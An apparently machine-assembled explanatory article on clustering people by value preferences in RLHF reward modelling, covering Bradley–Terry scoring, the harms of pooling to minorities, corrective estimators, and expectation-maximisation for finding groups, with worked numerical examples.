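# Clustering people by their value preferences in AI preference learning

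## What does it mean to group people by their values?

Clustering people by their value preferences is a family of machine-learning methods for AI systems that serve people who want different things. These methods start with a record of people's choices, such as which of two chatbot answers they liked better or which of two train journeys they would take. An algorithm then sorts the people into a few groups whose members seem to weigh values similarly (speed against thrift, say, or candour against tact) and fits one model of preferences to each group. Developers usually take the simpler approach of fitting a single model to everyone's choices, and the AI system then aims for whatever that model scores highly.

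Developers can also group people by something other than their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that developers who train several models typically cluster people either by demographics or by preference patterns inferred from their answers. Clustering by value preferences is the second approach. The groups aren't set in advance, so they depend heavily on what a choice reveals about a person and on what counts as "alike".

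### From choices to scores

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their judgements, usually from which of two options they prefer. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chatbots such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that comparisons are practical because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. For a question about the president of South Africa, one model's answer was Jacob Zuma and another's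 was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that such facts can change. The person preferred the second answer.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. The data contain only choices between answers, not correct scores, so the method needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

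That rule is the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every option has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one option to another is its share of their combined strength. An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the version that reward models use:

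P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. For each recorded choice, the learner computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer was ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it was behind by 1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

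The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all of one person's scores changes no prediction. Comparing two people's raw scores therefore can't show who likes option A more, but we can compare the choices that their scores imply.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the plain form of the formula also assumes that all annotators (the people who supply the judgements) share one underlying preference mechanism, and that their contradictions are noise around it. A common fix gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter, β, which multiplies the difference in scores. A careful annotator has a large β and a careless one has a β near zero. This accounts for carelessness but not disagreement, because an annotator with any positive β still favours the higher-scoring option, so modelling two people who reliably choose opposite options requires two sets of scores.

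Grouping annotators by their values assumes that their clicks express preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often do not, and that the field should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before building models of individuals. The problem may be worse for clustering, because random answers tend to cancel out in a single model of all annotators, while a clustering algorithm can form a group from them that looks like a shared point of view.

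### Values, grounding and weights

A reward model scores options without showing which values explain the scores. To say that someone chose the cheap train *because* thrift matters to them, we need to break the score down by value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this in two layers. The grounding, which is shared across people, scores how well each option serves each named value. The value system is the set of preferences that follows from the weight a person gives each value. In the simplest and most common version, an option's total score for a person is the weighted sum of its grounding scores.

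Four travellers are choosing between two train journeys. Option A is slow and cheap, scoring 0.5 on speed and 0.9 on thrift. Option B is fast and expensive, scoring 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on thrift. The travellers agree on these scores and differ only in how much weight they give to speed and thrift.

| Traveller | Weight on speed | Weight on thrift | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
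| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | A |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | B |
| Carla | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.65 | B |
| Dan | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.35 | A |

Ana's score for A is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. She and Ben both rank speed above thrift, yet Ana takes A, the slower train. Her choice is rational because A's lead on thrift (0.6) is twice B's lead on speed (0.3), so a traveller picks B only if speed has more than two-thirds of the weight.

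Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the same point with a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still prefers a slower highway to a congested city route, because the highway saves so much fuel. Some other approaches apply values in strict order of importance, which would require Ana to take the fast train.

The weighted sum relies on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that values trade off at a constant rate, so that enough thrift always makes up for lost speed. This does not hold for someone who would not give up safety for any saving. The second is that everybody understands the value labels in much the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may not, and give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload. Two colleagues who both put fairness first but mean different things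 by it will choose different rotas, and a learner with only one fairness score will wrongly assign one of them a lower weight on fairness.

### When are two people's preferences similar?

The four travellers can be grouped in several ways, depending on what counts as similar.

If people count as similar when they rank values in the same order, Ana, Ben and Carla belong together and Dan is on his own. The literature typically represents a value system as a preference ranking over values, according to *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023). Rankings are easy to collect in a survey and easy to explain, but they discard the information that leads Ana and Ben to choose different trains.

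If similar means having *nearby weights*, Ana and Carla are the most similar pair, with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 on speed. Ben is further away, and Dan is the furthest. This definition takes into account how strongly each person holds a priority. But Ana's weight is below the two-thirds threshold and Carla's is above it, so they disagree about the only choice in the example.

If similar means *making the same choices*, Ana belongs with Dan, and Ben with Carla. But Ana and Dan have opposite priorities and just happen to agree about these two trains. If they had to choose between a journey that scores 0.9 on speed and 0.4 on thrift and one that scores 0.4 on speed and 0.8 on thrift, Ana would take the fast one and Dan the cheap one.

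None of these definitions is right in general. Weights have meaning only relative to the scale of the grounding, which is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that they need careful interpretation. Suppose the designers change the scale for thrift so that every thrift score halves. To still describe Ana correctly, they must double her weight on thrift relative to speed, which turns (0.6, 0.4) into roughly (0.43, 0.57) once the two sum to one again. Ana makes the same choices as before, but thrift now has a larger weight than speed. A ranking taken from fitted weights has the same problem. Choices don't change with the scale, but they depend on which options people are asked to compare. If the only comparison had been between one train and another that was both slower and more expensive, all four travellers would have looked identical.

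Methods differ in which meaning they use. In an earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) measure how far two value systems differ by counting the comparisons on which the two would lead to different choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) works with weights and forms no groups. It describes each person by a mixture of a few shared reward functions, which the algorithm learns without labelling them as particular values. So a claim that a population "contains three value groups" is hard to assess without knowing which kind of similarity produced them.

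### One model, a few models, or one each

The 2025 paper uses an argument from social science to explain why people might form groups by their values. Through socialisation, the process by which a society passes on its values, people who grow up in the same milieu absorb much of the same culture, so their value systems should resemble each other more than those of strangers do. On this view, a society holds several value systems, and Liscio and colleagues add that where people gather around different ones, a single consensus may represent no individual. The socialisation argument gives a reason to expect resemblance within a milieu, but it does not establish how many groups there are or whether there are clear gaps between them.

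Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, call the corresponding goal pluralism. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) defines a pluralistic system as one that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. Such a system might set out all the reasonable answers to a question, take on a particular perspective when asked, or match the spread of answers in a population.

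The number of models, K, can range from one to the number of people. When K is one, a single reward model, the pooled model, is fitted to everybody's answers. It needs the least data because it learns from every comparison, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that most RLHF methods still assume a single underlying reward function. Differences between people often disappear before training, since standard practice is to merge annotators' judgements by majority vote or a similar rule, according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). If conflicting answers do reach the model, they average out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the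 two replies about equally and serves neither user. The same would happen with the four travellers, who split two against two, so the best single prediction gives each option a 50% chance.

At the other end, each person has their own model. No difference between people is lost, but each model has only one person's answers to learn from. This is a bigger problem when there is more to learn. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the internal representation of LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, at 4,096 numbers per answer, so even the simplest reward model built on it has 4,096 coefficients to estimate. Few people will ever answer enough questions for that. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used a dataset of Reddit summaries in which 40 annotators had supplied about 3,750 comparisons each, but trained on 150 or fewer per person to imitate realistic conditions. In PRISM, each user contributed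 only a handful of dialogues.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested both extremes, a separate model for each user and one pooled model for everyone. The separate models did poorly because they couldn't use data from other users. A method that described each new user as a mixture of shared reward factors beat the pooled model by 10 to 15% on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with fewer than ten answers from the user. Sharing information across users can make very small samples useful. The accuracy of *P-GenRM* (2026), another personalised model, rose from about 60% with one comparison per user to about 73% with three, and a fourth added nothing. These methods are alternatives to clustering, since they share information across people without putting anyone in a group.

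Clustering pools data from the people in each group, so it ignores differences within a group. The learner also has to work out who belongs in which group while it is still learning what each group wants, usually through expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two tasks. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020), a theoretical study of models trained on many users' data, describes how much data this requires. For a clustered model to carry over to new data, the average number of examples per person should exceed the logarithm of K, the number of clusters, and the average number per cluster should exceed a measure of the model's flexibility. Setting K to one gives a single pooled model, and setting it to the number of people gives each person a separate model. The first condition is mild because logarithms grow slowly, but the second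 rules out a flexible model for every person unless each supplies enough examples.

The 2025 study of value systems in societies gives figures for part of this range, using a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. One model for everybody can learn from all 3,492 choices, three models have 1,164 each on average, and one model per person would have nine. Nine choices are far too few for a reward model with thousands of coefficients. They are more workable for a value system with weights on three named values, where only two numbers are free, and this is a large part of the appeal of a shared grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that a single value system reproduced 80.7% of a person's choices on average, two reproduced 81.5%, and three reproduced 84.5%. Going from one value system to three is a modest gain, about one additional choice reproduced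 for every three people.

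## What is lost when one reward model is fitted to people who disagree?

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways, A and B. Sixty per cent of people choose A with probability 0.85. The other 40% strongly dislike A and choose it with probability 0.02. The developers collect many choices without recording who made them, and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all of them.

| | Share of people | Chance of choosing A | A's lead in score |
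|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Minority | 40% | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| Pooled model | 100% | 0.518 | 0.07 |
| Average of people's own leads | 100% | – | −0.52 |

Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts a probability p into a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. The pooled data contain only the overall rate at which people choose A, which is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.518. To match it, the model gives A a small lead, and a chatbot trained on those scores learns to give answer A. But the average of people's own leads is 0.6 × 1.73 + 0.4 × (−3.89), or about −0.52, which favours B by much more than the pooled model favours A.

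The two figures diverge because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little even when the preference behind it becomes much stronger. If the minority disliked A even more and chose it only twice in a thousand times, the average lead would drop to −1.44, but the pooled rate would only fall from 0.518 to 0.511. The majority alone contributes 0.51 to that rate, so the minority could never bring it below one half, however much it disliked A.

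The pooled model also describes everyone badly. It always predicts A, which is right for 51.8% of choices, while two models, one for each group, get 90.2% right. The pooled model would also be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked A 51.8% of the time. In that case, A really would be the better answer on average, by 0.07.

### Can one person's score be compared with another's?

The figure of −0.52 assumes that a lead of 1 means the same strength of preference for everyone. Log-odds measure how consistently someone chooses, and people can be consistent because they care a lot or because they read the answers carefully. If the minority are just careful readers, one unit on their scale may represent less preference than one unit on the majority's. If it represents less than about two-thirds as much, the average favours A again. The choices alone don't determine how the two scales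 compare.

Economists have a well-known argument for adding up utilities (numbers for how much each person values an outcome). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take average utility as their target and cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever all individuals are, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't fit their case exactly, because their utilities describe outcomes that are certain, not gambles. Data on how long people take to choose can help measure how strong their preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that stronger preferences produce faster decisions,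 and derives an unbiased estimate of the average preference from anonymous people. Averaging still assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people to some degree.

Someone who denies that scores can be compared between people can't claim that the pooled model gets the average wrong, because on that view there is no average. They can still accept the gap between 51.8% and 90.2%, which is only a difference in how many predictions were correct, and the point that pooling is a way of settling a disagreement. On that last point, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral "human preference", only a score that depends on how the developers sampled comparisons and which loss they minimized. Separate models for separate groups avoid the problem as long as nobody adds their scores together.

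### Pooling as a voting rule

With two options, the pooled model gives the higher score to whichever one people choose more often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with more options, the pooled scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

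When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each option's total predicted wins against its rivals equal its actual wins (apart from a small correction if the developers penalize large scores). A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the options that win most overall get the highest scores. Matching these totals does not ensure that the model predicts any particular pair correctly.

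Adding a third option can change which answer the reward model ranks first. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. Then 60% prefer A to B and A to C, while everyone prefers B to C. Adding up each answer's win rates against the other two gives A 1.2, B 1.4 and C 0.4, so B comes first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rates gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's and predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the model would have ranked A first.

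According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), pooled fitting follows the majority on each pair if every comparison has only a single evaluator. This doesn't solve the problem in general, because majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. The paper also reports that, for general preferences, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows.

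Borda count and average utility can rank options very differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The information annoys them slightly but matters enormously to the poorer students, and pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. More data wouldn't solve this, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. The same paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. (In the 60/40 example, the strength of preferences can be recovered, but only from each group's separate error rates.) Because Borda count is a voting rule, annotators who understand it may also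 gain by misreporting their preferences.

In an experiment on real data, researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on all the data, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The harmlessness model preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4% and the pooled model for 25.1%. Pooling also lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons from 72.6% to 68.2%. The raters had different instructions but not necessarily different values, so the experiment shows the effect of combining two criteria in one score, not how often ordinary annotators differ this sharply.

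### A lower bound on the harm to a subgroup

Borda count describes the compromise, but it doesn't give the size of the loss for any particular group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a minimum. They divide the population into groups, each with its own reward parameters (the numbers that turn an answer's features into a score), and compare a group's parameters with those of the pooled model:

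distance between pooled and group parameters ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors, and ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. ε is the distance between the group's choice probabilities and those of a reference group, minus the largest distance between the reference group and any other group. With only two groups there is no third group to compare, so ε is the distance between the two, which in the 60/40 example is 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. The bound rises when a group has more unusual preferences or a smaller share of the data.

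The bound is loose. If A has a single feature of +1 and B has a single feature of −1, then D is 1 and the minority's parameter must be at least 0.12 away from the pooled one. The actual distance is 1.98, about sixteen times as much.

A second result carries this through to the trained chatbot. The "alignment gap" is the difference, by the group's own reward, between a chatbot trained for that group alone and the chatbot trained on the pooled reward. Both objectives include the usual penalty for straying from the original language model. Chakraborty and colleagues state that

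alignment gap ≥ λ · ε(1 − η) / (64 τ² L D²)

where τ is the strength of the penalty (a heavily penalized chatbot hardly moves, whatever the reward), L is a constant that depends on how small the chatbot's answer probabilities can get, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is large when the answers vary in every direction that the features can describe. The proof supports only a weaker version. It squares the distance between the parameters, so ε(1 − η) should be squared as well, and in the running example this replaces 0.50 with 0.25.

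The theorem is presented as an impossibility result, but it depends on several assumptions. Rewards must be linear in fixed features, data must be unlimited, and one group must stand out as the most distant. The pooled model must also reproduce the population's average choice probabilities exactly, which a single Bradley–Terry model often can't do with more than two options. In the three-answer example, it predicted 42% instead of 60%. If there are more features than answers, λ is zero and so is the bound. More importantly, the benchmark is a chatbot made for one group alone. When groups want opposite things, any single chatbot will fall short of that benchmark for at least one group, so the theorem is as much an argument against having one chatbot as against pooling the data.

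The paper's experiments are easier to interpret. In one, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured its accuracy for each group.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
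|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the harm to the minority occurs as the majority-to-minority ratio rises from 1:1 to 2:1, when the model's accuracy falls by over 20 points for the minority and rises by six for the majority. From 2:1 onward, the model is less accurate than chance for the minority. This can therefore happen to a minority as large as a third, although these annotators were simulated and given deliberately opposite tastes.

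Another experiment, with the small language model GPT-2 and film reviews, shows that pooling can fail a minority even when its preferences are compatible with the majority's. Of the simulated people, 80% wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, but training on the pooled reward produced long, positive ones. The paper's alternative method learns a reward model for each group by expectation-maximisation, then trains for whichever group is worst off. It produced short, positive reviews.

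### Correcting the average without finding groups

If the problem with pooling is that it gets the average wrong, it may be possible to correct the average without dividing people into groups. Aouad and colleagues propose doing this by changing the loss function.

If scores are linear in the features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled model recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is proportional to the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the probability that they choose the first answer. People who are torn between answers therefore count for more than people with firm preferences. As a rough illustration, the variance in the 60/40 example is 0.128 for a member of the majority and 0.020 for a member of the minority, so each majority member gets about six and a half times the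 weight of each minority member.

The sign estimator looks for scores that put the chosen option ahead in as many comparisons as possible. It treats every choice that contradicts the scores as an equal error, however far apart the two scores are. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under symmetry, the vote splits evenly when two options have equal average utility, and otherwise the majority chooses the option with the higher average.

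Ordinary pooling can fail even in this favorable case. For example, two equally large groups might score answers on two features, one group with weights of 2 and −1 and the other with weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature shouldn't count. But because the second group's preferences are milder, they influence the pooled fit more, and the second feature ends up with a positive weight.

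The symmetry assumption is restrictive, though, and the 60/40 example violates it. A majority of choices favours A, so the sign estimator picks A, as the pooled model does. The method doesn't help when a small minority with strong preferences faces a large majority with mild ones, which is the case people worry about.

To test the estimator, Aouad and colleagues built a population whose true average they could compute. They took 200 "digital twins", profiles based on real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions, and had GPT-4o-mini play each one on 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted 2,880 preference weights to each twin and averaged the weights across twins. The pooled model's weights pointed 63° away from this true average, where 90° would mean no relation. The sign estimator cut the angle to 41°. In the paper's most detailed results, the pooled model disagreed with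 the true average on 11.6% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8.2% (other passages give slightly different figures). When the researchers increased the variance of the twins' preferences twelvefold, the disagreement rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

So the estimator helps, even though these twins don't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The exact loss is also so hard to minimize that the authors use a smooth approximation.

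The researchers also compared the sign estimator with clustering. An EM algorithm adapted from MaxMin-RLHF sorted users into two, three or five groups, fitted a model to each, and averaged the models weighted by group size. Two groups beat the ordinary pooled model, three and five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all. This is good evidence that clustering is a roundabout way to estimate an average, but weak evidence against clustering for other purposes. The researchers hadn't built any groups into the simulation, each simulated user supplied only five comparisons in the described dataset, and the score measured only closeness to the average. Even a perfect estimate of the average would choose one answer for everybody in the 60/40 example and leave one side unhappy.

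### When is one model enough?

The digital twin results are also a decent argument for pooling. Two randomly chosen twins differed by 10 percentage points on average in their chance of preferring an answer, and with disagreement that mild, the pooled model agreed with the true average on about 88% of pairs. In the Swiss train survey, three value systems reproduced only a few percentage points more of people's choices than one did. A developer with limited data could reasonably decide that gains of this size aren't worth the effort. Each additional group also leaves less data per model, and Aouad and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the poor results with three and five groups.

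Some disagreement is just noise. If people share the same preferences but sometimes misclick or lose concentration, the pooled model is the right one, and fitting separate models to groups of them adds error without adding information. The choice between pooling and clustering therefore depends heavily on how much of the disagreement between real annotators is noise, which none of these studies measures.

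In theory, a single reward model is safe when everybody ranks the options in the same order and differs only in how strongly they hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is also safe when disagreement behaves like noise, meaning that individuals' deviations from each option's average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option (plus a mild technical condition). Errors of attention might behave this way, but differences in values usually won't, because someone who dislikes one long-winded answer will probably dislike the next one too.

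Developers can check whether something unrecorded is affecting people's judgements without knowing any groups in advance. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, then calculate how much of the variation in scores is explained by differences between the answers. The proportion was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they mixed the two. A low proportion shows that there is an unrecorded influence, but that could be carelessness as well as differences in values. If developers have some idea of the groups, they can measure the pooled model's accuracy for each one, since an overall figure can hide a minority for whom the model does worse than chance.

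Sometimes the data only allow fitting a single reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) observes that if users are anonymous and give as few as one comparison each, we cannot cluster them and estimate a reward for each cluster. Clustering requires several choices per person and a record of which choices came from the same person.

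## How can a learner find the groups and their reward models together?

The learner starts with only a record of who chose what. We could fit a reward model to each group's choices in the ordinary way if we knew who belonged to each group, but to place people in groups, we would need the reward models, so that we could match each person with the one that best predicts their choices. The standard approach is to write down how probable the record is under any given set of groups and models, then adjust both to make it as probable as possible.

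### The mixture likelihood

Suppose N people each make several comparisons, and K clusters have one reward model each. Cluster k contains a share ηₖ of the population. Let pₖ(i, j) be the probability that model k gives, by the Bradley–Terry formula, to the choice person i made in comparison j. If person i belongs to cluster k, the probability of all their choices is the product of these numbers. The cluster is unknown, so the formula averages over all K of them, weighted by size:

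P(all choices of person i) = Σₖ ηₖ Πⱼ pₖ(i, j)

Multiplying this over all N people gives the mixture likelihood of the dataset. When K is one, it is the likelihood of the pooled model.

The product over comparisons sits inside the sum over clusters because a person stays in the same cluster for all their choices. This is where the information about groups comes from. Take the earlier 60/40 example, and let everyone face the choice between A and B twice. Two choices by the same person agree 83% of the time, but two choices by randomly selected people agree only 50% of the time. A pooled model predicts 50% in both cases, while a mixture of two models can reproduce both figures. (Whether a dataset contains enough information to recover the right mixture is a separate problem.)

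Economists fitted this kind of likelihood long before anyone trained a chatbot on people's choices. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) traces the idea to two papers on how people choose between discrete options. McFadden and Train (2000) studied mixed logit models, which let tastes vary randomly from person to person and usually replace the sum over clusters with an integral. Greene and Hensher (2003) contrasted these with the latent-class model, in which people belong to a few unobserved classes with one set of tastes each. Boxall and Adamowicz (2002) had already used the latent-class approach in environmental economics. A mixture of reward models is a latent-class model that uses a neural network instead of a short list of attributes.

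Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, developed much the same method. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), Babeş and colleagues used EM to group demonstrations by intention while fitting a reward function to each intention. Choi and Kim (2012) put a Bayesian prior on the grouping, so the number of reward functions didn't have to be fixed in advance.

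### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

There are almost 550 billion ways to split 40 people into two groups, which is too many to try. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and improves it by alternating between two steps. The E-step uses the current models to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each cluster. The M-step uses those probabilities to update the cluster sizes and refit the models.

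```
choose K starting reward models; set every share η_k to 1/K
repeat until the objective stops improving:

    E-step, for each person i:
        for each cluster k:
            s_k = log η_k + sum over j of log p_k(i, j)
        soft:  q_ik = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_K))
        hard:  q_ik = 1 for the largest s_k, and 0 for the rest

    M-step, for each cluster k:
        η_k = average of q_ik over all N people
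        refit model k, giving each comparison by person i
            the weight q_ik in the usual penalty
```

The code adds logarithms because multiplying thousands of probabilities produces numbers too small for a computer to store.

The reason soft EM works is an inequality. Write Pₖ for the probability of one person's choices under model k. For any set of positive weights qₖ that sum to one,

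log Σₖ ηₖPₖ ≥ Σₖ qₖ log(ηₖPₖ / qₖ)

The two sides are equal when the weights are the probabilities from the E-step, so after the E-step, the right-hand side, summed over people, equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then raises the right-hand side while holding the weights fixed, and the log-likelihood must rise by at least as much. This holds for any update that reduces the weighted penalty, so a learner using neural networks doesn't have to fit all K of them to convergence in every round, which would take a great deal of compute.

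Hard EM maximizes a slightly different objective, which replaces the sum over clusters with its largest term, so each person counts only towards the model that explains them best. It takes less compute because each comparison trains one model in the M-step instead of K.

### One person's assignment

Suppose there are two clusters, and a person has answered five questions. The table gives the probability of each of their answers under each cluster's current model.

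| Answer | Under cluster 1 | Under cluster 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| All five | 0.121 | 0.0252 | 4.80 |

The third answer gives no evidence about the person's cluster, because it is equally likely under both models. The fifth is evidence for cluster 2, but the first, second and fourth together are stronger evidence for cluster 1. Overall, the answers are 4.8 times as probable under cluster 1 as under cluster 2.

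If the clusters are equally large, the probability that the person belongs to cluster 1 is 4.8 / 5.8, or 0.83. If cluster 1 holds only a fifth of the population, the starting odds of belonging to it are 1 to 4, and the probability is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. With that probability, the soft M-step counts the person's five comparisons as 2.7 for cluster 1 and 2.3 for cluster 2.

Hard assignment puts this person entirely in cluster 1 in both cases, so a probability close to one half affects the models as much as a fairly high one. Among 100 people with the same evidence and a 0.55 probability of belonging to cluster 1, we would expect about 45 to belong to cluster 2, but hard EM trains cluster 1's model on all 100. Some versions also leave out the cluster sizes (the log η_k term), so they would still assign this person to cluster 1 if it held 10% of the population, even though the probability would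 then be only 0.35.

The difference between soft and hard assignment disappears as a person gives more answers. If the person gave another fifteen answers with the same pattern of probabilities, the ratio would be 4.8 to the fourth power, about 530, and the probability would exceed 0.99 even for the smaller cluster. This calculation treats a person's answers as independent once we know their cluster. But people in a cluster still differ, and near-identical questions will repeatedly pick up the same personal quirk. If the fourth question had appeared four times in slightly different wording, with the same answer each time, the ratio would jump from 4.8 to 130. The learner would then be 99% sure of the person's cluster, even though the repeats added almost no new information.

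### How hard assignment exaggerates differences

Hard assignment also distorts the models. Suppose everyone makes five choices between a short answer and a long one, and each cluster's model is a single number, the probability of choosing the short answer. Half the population chooses short answers 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Hard EM will put everyone with three or more short choices in one cluster and everyone else in the other, which misplaces 32% of people. In the data, people in the first cluster chose the short answer 70% of the time and people in the second 30%, because the algorithm grouped them by those same choices. Refitting the models to 70% and 30% changes nobody's assignment, so the algorithm stops. Given enough people, the mixture likelihood is highest at the correct values of 60% and 40%.

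Suppose there are no groups, and everyone chooses by tossing a coin. Hard EM still produces two clusters, whose members chose the short answer 69% and 31% of the time. The clusters seem to have opposite tastes, but if the same people answered five more questions, both clusters would choose the short answer about half the time. Inattentive annotators can create false clusters in this way, and the risk is greatest when each person supplies only a few comparisons.

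When each person has made hundreds of comparisons, soft and hard EM give nearly the same result, and hard EM takes less compute because it trains each language model on a fraction of the data. Soft EM seems worth the extra compute when each person has made few comparisons, as in PRISM.

### Bad starts and empty clusters

EM never makes its objective worse, but it can stop at a solution much worse than the best one. The simplest failure occurs when all K models start out identical, so the starting models have to differ. Otherwise, every person fits every cluster equally well, and soft EM gives every model the same update, which keeps them identical.

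The starting models can also differ in a way that leads EM to a poor solution. Suppose three equally large groups choose the short answer 90%, 30% and 10% of the time, with twenty choices per person. EM might begin with two models near the first group and one between the other two groups. The first two models will split the 90% group according to chance variation in its members' answers, while the third settles at about 20% and covers everyone else. One model per group would fit better, but hard EM cannot reach that solution because nearly everyone in the second and third groups fits the 20% model better than either of the other two. Soft EM may reach it slowly, or may not reach it at all.

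Clusters can also end up empty. In hard EM, a model that isn't the best fit for anyone gets no data, so the M-step leaves it unchanged and it will probably get none in the next round either. In soft EM, a cluster that loses members also loses share, which lowers people's probability of belonging to it in the next E-step. An empty cluster is the right outcome if K was too large. But it can also result from a bad starting point for the model, and then the learner ends up with fewer groups than the population has.

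The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. A common way to start is to pick K people at random and fit one model to each. With two equally large groups, two random people come from different groups half the time. With three equal groups, the chance that three people cover all of them is 22%, and with five groups and five people it is below 4%. For three groups, ten attempts raise the chance that at least one covers them all to 92%. Ten attempts are manageable for models with a few weights but difficult when each attempt means training several language models. A developer can also reseed an empty cluster with the people whom the current models explain worst. Some researchers instead change the algorithm. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant called leaky EM, and other work adds an evolutionary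 search.

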